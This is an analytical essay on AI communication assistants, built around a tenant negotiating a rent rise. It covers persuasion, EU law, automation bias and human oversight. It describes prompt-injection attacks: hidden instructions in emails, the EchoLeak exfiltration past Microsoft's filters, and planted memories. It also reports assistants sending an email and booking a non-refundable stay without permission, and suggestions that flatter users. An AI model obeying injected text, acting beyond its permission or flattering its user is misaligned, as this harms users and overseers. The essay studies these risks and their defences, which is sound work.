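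These two results are the most relevant to Ana, although the participants in both studies had asked for help and had little to lose. The writing experiments described earlier tested unrequested suggestions, but the suggestions concerned opinions and had no sponsor. No published experiment has yet combined an unrequested suggestion, a hidden sponsor and a decision that matters to the user.

### The case for doubt

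Sceptics point out that the effects fade. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of the change remained a month later. The study also found that using personal data, which assistants have in abundance, made persuasion only slightly more effective. Akbulut and colleagues note that the evidence conflicts, since Sandra Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. However, the *Science* study was much larger.

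Laboratory results may also overstate effects in ordinary life, where people aren't paid to read a whole message. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaigning in US general elections, and their best estimate of its effect on whom people voted for was zero. Commercial influence can also be weaker than expected. Digiday reports that advertisers on ChatGPT are unsure whether clicks lead to purchases, even though the chatbot has access to what people are asking about.

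These are good reasons to doubt that assistants will soon control what people believe, but they are less reassuring about particular decisions. Voters in a general election usually have a party and have heard the arguments, whereas Ana has no firm view about a fair rent, and an assistant needs to influence her only until she presses send. The tests of personalisation mostly used questionnaire answers, which are a poor substitute for years of messages that show when she gives in. Such a record may also add little, since even people who know someone intimately often fail to persuade them.

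### What Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits

The European Union has banned some manipulation by AI since 2 February 2025. Article 5 of the AI Act applies when a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead someone to a decision she would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. All these conditions must be met, and each is difficult to prove in a case like Ana's. A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

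The word "purposefully" again raises the problem of intent. If the provider had set λ to 0.8, its records might show it, but if the assistant had learned to hurry people because quick exchanges scored well, nobody would have chosen that technique. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring a system's intention from its designers' aims, the product's purpose, or effects the company should have foreseen, as in negligence law. The European Commission also accepts in its guidelines that a system can learn manipulative techniques without its provider intending harm.

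Distortion is harder to prove, because it depends on what Ana would have done without the recommendation. Her records show only that she saw "accept" and sent it. Suppose an experiment found that 50% of tenants accept when the assistant recommends it and 40% accept when it doesn't. If the recommendation didn't cause anyone to refuse, it changed the decision of 10 of every 50 tenants who accepted, or one in five. So a particular tenant who complained would probably have accepted anyway. This kind of evidence is more useful because the Act also covers distortion of a group's behaviour, but only the provider could easily run the experiment.

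Ana's loss of 840 a year is serious for someone on a low income, but it may not count as significant harm in law. *Manipulation and the AI Act* points out that trivial harms can add up over time, as when someone loses years to scrolling. Small losses to a million tenants would add up too, though how far a regulator could combine such losses is unclear. Akbulut and colleagues used a lower threshold for harm in their tests, partly because small harms to individuals may become large ones for a society.

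A second ban in Article 5 covers systems that exploit someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It can apply without a purposefully manipulative technique, but it still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. The Act gives extreme poverty as an example, so being short of money before the rent goes up would probably not be enough. Its preamble also states that ordinary, lawful advertising is not manipulative in itself, so a labelled ad next to Ana's replies would normally be allowed.

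EU consumer law may be more useful to Ana. Its rules on unfair commercial practices forbid a company from hiding the commercial purpose of what it tells consumers if this is likely to lead the average consumer into a transaction they would otherwise have avoided. A regulator would not have to prove significant harm or show what Ana would otherwise have done. If the letting firm's payment came to light, this would probably be the easier case to win.

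## How outsiders can steer the advice through the messages they send

Ana's landlord can influence her assistant without paying her provider, because the assistant reads whatever he writes. Suppose his email about the rent increase contains hidden instructions for any AI that reads it on how to describe the increase. Ana sees only a polite request for 1,320. Her assistant's summary adds that the new rent is normal for the area and that there is little point in negotiating, and the assistant moves "accept" to the top of its three suggested replies.

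This is prompt injection, which means placing text in material an AI reads so that the AI treats it as an instruction. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls it agent hijacking. It works because the provider's instructions, the landlord's email and the friend's text all reach the model as one stream of text. A language model has no equivalent of the separate channels a database can use for commands and data, which ensure that a customer's name never runs as a command. Providers can mark where an email begins and ends and train the model to give the text inside less authority, but the model doesn't always follow this training.

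An assistant can't ignore every instruction in an email either, because Ana needs to know about ones like "Please answer by Friday." The model has to work out whom the landlord is addressing and what Ana would want done, and it can get this wrong. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to disappear completely and compared it to scams, according to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a similar warning that month.

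The landlord could also claim openly that similar flats rent for 1,400. Ana's assistant would be wrong to repeat this without checking, but she could still find the claim in the email and see who made it. If he instead hides an instruction to the assistant, the claim seems to come from the assistant itself.

### False advice, leaks and planted memories

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair, August 2025) showed that outsiders could make Google's Gemini assistants give users false information by sending an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. An attacker needed the victim's email address and then had to wait for the victim to make a routine request, such as asking Gemini to read new emails. In one phishing attack, the attacker's request for personal details would appear in Gemini's own reply, but this attack was harder to complete because the user still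 had to provide the details. The researchers told Google, which added protections against these attacks.

An injection can also make an assistant leak information. Aim Labs, a security research group, found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data from anything in its context, without the victim clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (2025), named after the flaw, describes how the attack got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions and a second safeguard that removed links. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished the fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Nobody is known to have used the flaw against a real victim. Ana's landlord could learn from a leak like this that she can't afford to move.

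The third danger is that outsiders can make lasting changes to what the assistant remembers. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that its security researchers had examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different attempts by 31 companies to plant promotional notes in assistants' memories. The companies were in fields including health, finance and law. Most of the attempts were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking the button opened the reader's assistant with a pre-filled request that asked for a summary but also tried to make the assistant favour the company in future. Microsoft says it has added protections to Copilot and that several of the behaviours people reported no longer work. Users can also view and delete saved memories.

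Microsoft counted attempts, and their success varied between assistants and over time, so the report doesn't show how many people now get biased advice. Every case involved a real business, and the tools for making such buttons are free and advertised as a way to get recommended by AI. A letting firm could come to see a line addressed to the assistant in its standard letter as ordinary marketing.

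Outsiders can sometimes plant a memory without the user clicking a special button. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how text on a web page could change ChatGPT's memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. OpenAI had not deployed a fix when Tenable published. In November 2026, researchers at NebuSec showed that a malicious web page could let them read a user's conversations with Muse and rewrite its stored memories, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*. Much of that attack relied on conventional flaws in the software around the model, so a model that resisted every injection might not have prevented it. Meta fixed the flaws before publication, and there is no sign that anyone had exploited them.

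Of the three, a planted memory is the hardest for a user to trace. If the landlord's email left a note that Ana prefers to avoid arguments about rent, that note could soften the replies she sees next year, after she has deleted the email. She might not find the note on her memory page either. Jarin and colleagues found that some products reveal much more in conversation than they list there.

### How often attacks succeed

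Developers now publish success rates for these attacks, and the best models have improved quickly. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's safety tests, reports that single attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time. Attackers given 15 tries succeeded in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. According to TechFeed, the test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, using tools and operating a screen. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked in a separate test of 129 web browser scenarios.

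TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat but on 3.77% of indirect attacks, which are hidden in outside content. A communication assistant mostly faces indirect attacks. OpenAI reported a 2.87% failure rate against them for the newer GPT-6 Sol, according to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

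The gap between models is much larger than these figures suggest. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker in late 2026, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports its results for up to 15 attacks. Attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Anthropic's models did nearly as well as Gemini. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer for privacy may therefore get an assistant that strangers can steer much more easily. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses private test questions so that developers can't train on them. But Gray Swan also helped build the test that produced Anthropic's 2.0% figure, so the two results are not entirely independent.

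A low rate per attempt is less comforting when the attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The measured rates rise more slowly than that. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Opus 4.5. VentureBeat gives those for Opus 4.6, which was operating a screen without extra safeguards.

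| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

This is probably because nearly every attack fails in some situations, while in others an early attempt succeeds. Repeated attempts still help the attacker, since 15 tries against Opus 5 succeeded ten times as often as one. Success also depends heavily on the test used. In a coding environment, for example, none of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded.

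An attacker can also send one message to many people. If a message succeeded against 0.2% of assistants, sending it to a million would compromise about 2,000. This is a rough upper estimate, because the tests use strong attacks and email companies block many mass mailings before an assistant reads them. Still, a landlord with one tenant is probably a smaller threat than a letting firm or a scammer with a long mailing list.

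Some evidence from outside the laboratory is more encouraging. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which people emailed an assistant running Opus 4.6 and tried to make it reveal a secret. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, this result would make a success rate above about 0.05% unlikely. However, the assistant had explicit rules against revealing secrets, running commands or sending data out because of anything in an email, and a slanted summary of a rent increase would not break those rules.

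That also makes the published rates a weaker guide to Ana's risk. It is fairly easy to check whether an agent leaked a password or sent a payment, but harder to judge whether a summary made 1,320 sound slightly too reasonable. The published figures don't show how often hidden text has that effect.

### Defences and what they cost

The most dependable defence is to restrict what the assistant can read and send. In his comments on EchoLeak, Willison (2025) describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them stops this kind of leak. If Ana's assistant read the landlord's email in isolation, it couldn't reveal the friend's text to him, but it also couldn't use the text to suggest 1,250. Blocking outgoing connections would keep the assistant more useful to her, but it wouldn't protect her from false advice,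 because she acts on that herself.

Meta combines several such limits in Muse. Mathrubhumi describes an isolated virtual machine, stand-ins that keep real passwords from the main agent, and a second system called Sentinel that monitors outgoing traffic. NebuSec got past Sentinel and obtained login credentials, but the isolation confined the damage to one user's machine.

Developers can also try to separate untrusted text from instructions. Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting, which marks outside content so that the model can recognise it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Marking takes little effort, but it works only if the model follows the marks. Another Microsoft system, FIDES, tracks where information came from and enforces fixed rules about how an agent may use it. These rules are stronger because they don't depend on the model's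 judgement, but they are also less flexible. Almost any reply to the landlord depends on his email, so a strict rule against acting on untrusted text would stop the assistant from doing much of its job.

Filters that discard suspicious messages have a similar drawback. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) reports on a test of PromptGuard, a detector that removes any email or document it flags. Under one type of attack, it blocked slightly more injections than a rival defence, but the agent finished the user's real task only 16.19% of the time. If a filter discarded the landlord's email, Ana would be safe from his hidden text but might miss the Friday deadline.

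The rival defence, PIPETTE, trains the model to check before each action whether it serves what the user asked for. Its developers, at the University of Waterloo and two other universities, found that training on more attacks can make a model easier to hijack. A small model trained on 7,132 successful attacks was hijacked in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for one trained on 4,282. Many attacks in the larger set may have been the same trick in different words, so PIPETTE rewards its attack tool for finding new techniques. After PIPETTE training, standard attacks worked less than 0.5% of the time on average, and the small model completed slightly more ordinary tasks. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the difficult tasks.

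Asking the user before a sensitive act limits what a hijacked assistant can do alone, but interrupts users more often. This safeguard also depends on users taking the warning seriously. In September 2026, an outside researcher reported a flaw in Muse that could have exposed a user's emails and files. An attacker had to get the user to open a malicious page through Muse and then press "allow" on a security notice, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*. Meta responded by making its warnings more prominent.

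The software also has to ask the user every time before it acts. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674*, Katie Jacobs Stanton, an investor testing a personal assistant called Instinct, said it had sent a harmless email from her account without checking with her. The company behind Instinct later said it had made changes to prevent some actions. There is no sign that an outsider caused that email, but users had also reported that Instinct was easy to phish, according to SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns*. Someone who phished an assistant that skips confirmation could send messages in its user's name.

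Asking Ana to confirm doesn't help much with the slanted summary, because the summary would lead her to approve "accept." Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models without the user noticing, and every model proved vulnerable. A user who sees only the agent's final answer has little chance of catching such an attack, so the assistant could show the original message next to the summary. Ana could then notice that the landlord never said the rent was normal for the area. The software could also display any text the email program had hidden, which would probably make the negotiation end badly for the landlord.

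Reading the originals takes up the time the summary was supposed to save. It takes a minute for one important email, but few people would do it for fifty messages every morning, and an assistant that speaks through a headset can't show the original beside its summary. The original email also wouldn't reveal everything an injection had done. If the hidden text had made the assistant ignore the friend's message, Ana would have to remember the 1,230 herself.

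## Arguments for and against keeping a human in the loop

Ana's approval is a poor defence against a slanted summary, but that isn't enough reason to let the assistant answer her landlord without her. Keeping a human in the loop also serves purposes other than catching bad advice.

### What a person adds

Ana knows things that aren't in any message. She may have noticed that two other flats in the building are empty, or decided last night that she can't face another winter with the damp. An assistant that replied on its own wouldn't know either of these things. Giving it more access would help only with what somebody has written down or said near a microphone.

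The tenant is also entitled to turn down a good deal because she would rather move than pay this landlord any more. It is her money and her home, so the decision is hers even if the assistant always negotiates better terms than she could.

Someone also has to be accountable for the result. If Ana agrees to 1,250, the landlord can hold her to it and ask her what she meant. He can't do either with a language model, which has no money and nothing to lose. An agreement is worth more to him if the tenant has read it than if she might later say her software sent it.

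Finally, a person can stop a mistake before it takes effect. Ana can't reliably take back an email once she has sent it, but she may notice with a quick look beforehand that it offers 12,500 or is addressed to the wrong person. A Meta employee said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission, the kind of error that an approval step should prevent.

### How well people and AI decide together

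Most of these arguments rely on the assumption that a person who checks an AI's work improves the result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by combining the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, the combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

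The result depended on the task. When people had to choose between set options, the combination of person and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. When they had to create something, such as text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19. That gain could be due to chance, because only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each did the whole job, and the person then chose between the two answers.

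Ana's choice between accepting, proposing 1,250 and waiting is a decision task, and writing a polite and firm email to convey it is creative work. These results suggest that working with the assistant will improve her wording more reliably than her choice.

The results also depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. With the same design and an equally accurate AI, people spotted fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time, and the combination reached 69%, less than the AI's 73% alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to distrust the AI. In judging whether a rent is fair, Ana is probably more like the people reading hotel reviews.

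The same researchers later repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people again did better with AI than alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. If scores followed a bell curve, a random result from the combination would beat a random result from the better performer about 40% of the time.

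Results were better in experiments where people and AI divided the work. This is only a correlation, and those experiments may have differed in other ways too. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for this update. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, so they may have missed some errors.

These findings don't show that Ana should leave the decision to the assistant. The experiments compare the human-AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone, but Ana has to decide whom to trust before she knows the result. Picking the better performer afterwards also slightly overstates its advantage, since part of its lead may be luck. And the experiments needed tasks with measurable results, whereas nobody can score Ana's judgment about whether 50 a month is worth an argument.

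### Automation bias and approval by habit

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong, leads to two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by following bad advice, as Ana would if she sent a draft that contradicted her lease. An error of omission is a failure to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, if the assistant doesn't mention that Ana's lease fixes her rent until next summer, she may not think to check.

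In 1999, the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid responded to 97% of the important events. Those with an aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to alert them to, although their instruments showed the same information. So a mostly reliable assistant can make a person less attentive than they would have been alone.

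Frequent requests for approval cause a related problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention. The best current data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, whose users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure doesn't prove they are careless, because careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request was safe.

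Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker, a separate model that judges each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The human reviewers added little to the checker. They caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The reviewers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if they had done as well on these commands as they did overall.

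There are reasons to be careful with this result. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less attentive than someone protecting years of work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer without stopping. Its data from real use also support the result, since serious harm that the user had not asked for was more than twice as common in sessions with manual approval. But Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged all the sessions compared, and users chose which mode to work in.

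Anthropic made the automated checker the default for most individual Claude Code users in August, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

In the same data, however, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks. Some of them probably just wanted a different approach and had not spotted a danger. Still, plans arrive less often than permission requests and describe something the user cares about. Similarly, an engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses the automated checker for all the code he writes but switches back to manual review when Claude comments on a colleague's work.

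Ana could do the same by letting the assistant sort her mail and asking to see anything before it sends it to another person. She would probably give more thought to one question on Thursday about whether she wants to negotiate than to forty requests to open, label and file messages.

### When there is no time to check

Even an attentive person needs time to review a suggestion, and a phone call leaves very little. If Ana hears "offer 1,250" through her headset and repeats it, she approves the suggestion by saying it aloud, and the landlord hears the figure before she has had time to think about it. Professional reviewers can run out of time too. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Ben Green, who studies algorithms and fairness at the University of Michigan, as saying that people who oversee automated decisions often have many cases and a tight schedule.

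Ana can do some of the reviewing outside the call. Beforehand, she could tell the assistant not to suggest more than 1,230 and never to mention her savings. During the call, she could say that she will confirm everything in writing, which would give her until Friday to read the transcript and change her mind. These precautions protect her from agreeing too quickly, but she can't take back anything she reveals to the landlord, such as that she has nowhere else to go.

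### Who takes the blame

A person in the loop may also be blamed for failures she could hardly have prevented. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, when there was too little. Early news reports blamed human error, and Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the control room had no instrument that directly showed the water level, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters. The designers and managers were less visible than the operators.

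In another case, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver behind the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She was partly to blame, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but Uber had given her the dull task of watching a car that rarely required her to intervene.

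Ana could be in a similar position. If she sends a draft that mentions she can't afford a deposit, the provider can point out that she approved it. That is partly fair, because the sentence was on her screen. But it would be unfair to say she also approved leaving out an offer of 1,230, which the software removed before she saw the list. A reasonable rule would hold her responsible for what she could see and change, and the provider for the rest.

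*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. People follow bad recommendations and override good ones, sometimes in ways that add new bias. Requiring oversight then creates a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm because a person will supervise it, and can blame that person when the algorithm fails.

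This is a strong argument against using human review to excuse a poor system, but it doesn't justify removing people, because a poor system doesn't improve when nobody can overrule it. Green instead proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public be able to examine both before the system goes into use.

Green wrote about governments that make decisions about other people, but the demand for evidence also applies well to companies that sell assistants. Before claiming that user approval makes its product safe, a provider could plant bad suggestions in a test with consenting users and publish how many the users caught. Anthropic did something close to this for dangerous commands, and the result led it to rely less on approval. No provider has published a similar test of advice about what to say.

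### When the reviewer is the person being influenced

A communication assistant works by changing what its user thinks of doing, so the user's approval may not be an independent check on its advice. By the time Ana approves the offer of 1,250, for example, she has already read the assistant's reasons for it, and her approval may be a result of them. Most discussions of human oversight consider a reviewer who is separate from the process being checked, such as a doctor who checks an AI's reading of a scan.

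A short calculation shows when this matters. Suppose 90% of the assistant's suggestions are sound, and Ana approves 95% of the sound ones. If she approves a share q of the unsound ones, the chance that an approved suggestion is sound is

0.9 × 0.95 / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × q).

| Flaw in the unsound suggestions | Share she approves (q) | Chance that an approved suggestion is sound |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong name or sum | 20% | 97.7% |
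| A slant she can't see | 95% | 90.0% |
| Flattery she enjoys | 99% | 89.6% |

Each suggestion had a 90% chance of being sound before Ana looked at it. If the possible flaw is a wrong name or sum, her approval cuts the chance that the suggestion is bad from 10% to about 2%. If the possible flaw is a slant she can't see, her approval adds no evidence, because she approves sound and unsound suggestions equally often. If the suggestion flatters her, her approval is slight evidence against it. Ratings from Claude's users showed that this last case is realistic.

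So approval is weak evidence that there is no hidden bias, but it is better evidence that there are no plain mistakes, because Ana can still read a number even if software has influenced her view of the landlord.

Requiring the user's approval is also worth keeping for acts that nobody can undo, even when that approval is poor evidence that the act is wise. Suppose the assistant has persuaded Ana to give notice on her flat. If she has to confirm this herself, ideally a day later, she has time to calm down or talk to her sister. The benefit comes from the delay, so it doesn't depend on Ana spotting anything wrong with the advice.

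One reply is that people have always approved advice from those who influence them. A patient consents to an operation after the surgeon argues for it. But in many countries, the law gives that consent full weight only if the surgeon has explained the main risks and alternatives. By that standard, Ana's approval would count for more if the screen showed where the 1,250 came from and which replies the software had dropped. If it shows her neither, the provider has much less reason to treat her click as proof that the advice was good.

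### Reviewing less, but more carefully

If people's attention is limited, it matters a great deal which decisions they review carefully. Suppose Ana's assistant makes 1,000 proposals in a year and 50 of them are bad. If it asks her to approve all 1,000, she might read a random 30% carefully and click through the rest. Those 300 would include about 15 bad proposals, and if careful reading catches 80% of them, she would stop about 12 of the 50.

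Now suppose the software asks her only about the 100 riskiest proposals, which include 40 of the bad ones. Because the requests are rarer, she reads 90% of them carefully and again catches 80% of the bad ones she reads. She stops

40 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 28.8,

or about 29. She catches more than twice as many while reading 90 proposals instead of 300. But 21 bad proposals still take effect, including ten that she never had a chance to review.

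The improvement depends on how well the software identifies risk. Its list of 100 would have to include at least 17 bad proposals to do as well as the random reading, and 100 chosen at random would include only about five. Software can plausibly reach that level for payments, deletions and messages to new recipients, because their risks are obvious. An offer of 1,250 that should have been 1,230 looks like routine correspondence, so the software would probably not list it. If most of the 50 bad proposals were slightly slanted advice, neither the list nor the random reading would help much.

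The example also assumes that Ana catches a larger share of bad proposals than people did in Anthropic's test, where they caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. At that rate, she would stop about seven of the 40 bad proposals on the shorter list. Effective oversight therefore requires better review as well as fewer requests for approval.

### Deciding first, waiting and getting a second opinion

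One way to improve human review is to make people think before they see the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested this by asking 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient that had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. To see it, others had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

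When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64% of the time. In the other three groups combined, this fell to 48%, with no significant difference between the three methods. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. But people who had no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so the extra thinking reversed less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by the bad advice.

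Over all the questions, including those where the AI was right, people using the methods were about as accurate as those who saw the advice immediately, and both groups were more accurate than people without AI. The methods mainly changed which mistakes people made. They also helped people who enjoy difficult thinking more than people who don't, even though the second group may need more help.

A pause or a question probably also has to direct people's attention to the right thing. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft produced by an AI. Three of the plans contained a planted error. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

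Participants asked to identify assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and those asked the "what if" question accepted the most. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that either task is better than none. Doing both was no better than identifying assumptions alone. Yet participants considered the "what if" question more helpful than identifying assumptions. A provider that chose safeguards by asking users which they liked could therefore pick one that doesn't work.

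For Ana, a question about assumptions might be "This offer assumes that you want to stay. Is that right?" She can answer it in a few seconds, and she knows the answer better than the assistant does. Asking her what would happen if she offered 1,100 instead would mostly make her guess how the landlord would respond.

Another option is to add a second person, but that doesn't necessarily help. In a simulated flight, Skitka and her colleagues found in 2000 that pairs were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation had not flagged and to follow its wrong instructions. Both members of a pair were using the same automated aid. A friend would probably be more useful to Ana if he read the landlord's email and formed his own opinion before seeing the three replies.

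An independent model can check far more than a friend would be willing to read, and the 89% in Anthropic's test shows how well this can work for dangerous commands. Judging advice is harder because bad suggestions often break no clear rule. A second model might also miss the same problems as the first, particularly if the same company trained both. The check would be most independent if another company ran the second model, but Ana would then have to let that company read her messages too.

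Outside testers can improve the checker itself. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing Anthropic's checker with artificial attacks and shared some that had worked. After Anthropic made changes, the checker missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%. It also caught about half of the previously successful attacks that Apollo had kept secret, so the improvement was not limited to the attacks Apollo had shared.

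To find slanted advice, auditors would need logs from many users, covering both the suggestions the software displayed and those it removed. Providers could hide names and exact addresses, but the logs would still contain the words of people who never consented, such as landlords and friends. This is a real loss of privacy, though a modest sample under strict rules would expose far fewer people than the assistants do. No published study has measured whether such audits improve the assistants' advice.

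### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

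These rules don't apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that lawmakers postponed the original general date of 2 August 2026. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules.

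Most consumer assistants will remain outside Article 14 even then, because helping a tenant answer her landlord is not on the list of high-risk uses. The article is also written for organisations that use a system and appoint somebody to oversee it. Ana uses her assistant for private purposes, so she is not a "deployer" with duties under the Act. Article 14 would apply if an employer used an assistant to assess job applicants, or if a pair of glasses inferred the landlord's mood from his voice, because the Act lists both uses as high-risk.

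Extending Article 14 to Ana's assistant might not achieve much anyway. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The failed warnings in the writing experiments suggest that making users aware of the bias is also a weak remedy. In Skitka's study of pairs, training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not omission. A rule about what the software displays, such as the source of each figure, would be easier to enforce than a rule about what users keep in mind.

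Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, protects the person a decision is about. She has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her. This right has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, she can still give her view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. If a letting firm's software rejected Ana's application for another flat with no human involvement, she could probably rely on this right.

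The word "solely" leaves a loophole that Green also discusses. The firm could have an employee click "confirm" on every rejection and claim that a human had decided. European regulators have tried to close this loophole by requiring meaningful involvement from someone with the authority and competence to change the result. The EU's highest court went further in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to lend.

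Under that ruling, advice can amount to a decision when the person receiving it nearly always follows it. But the case was about a bank's decision on a customer, and the reasoning probably doesn't extend to Ana's assistant, because she is deciding about her own affairs. Article 22 would protect her from a letting firm that left the decision entirely to its software, but not from relying just as heavily on her own assistant.
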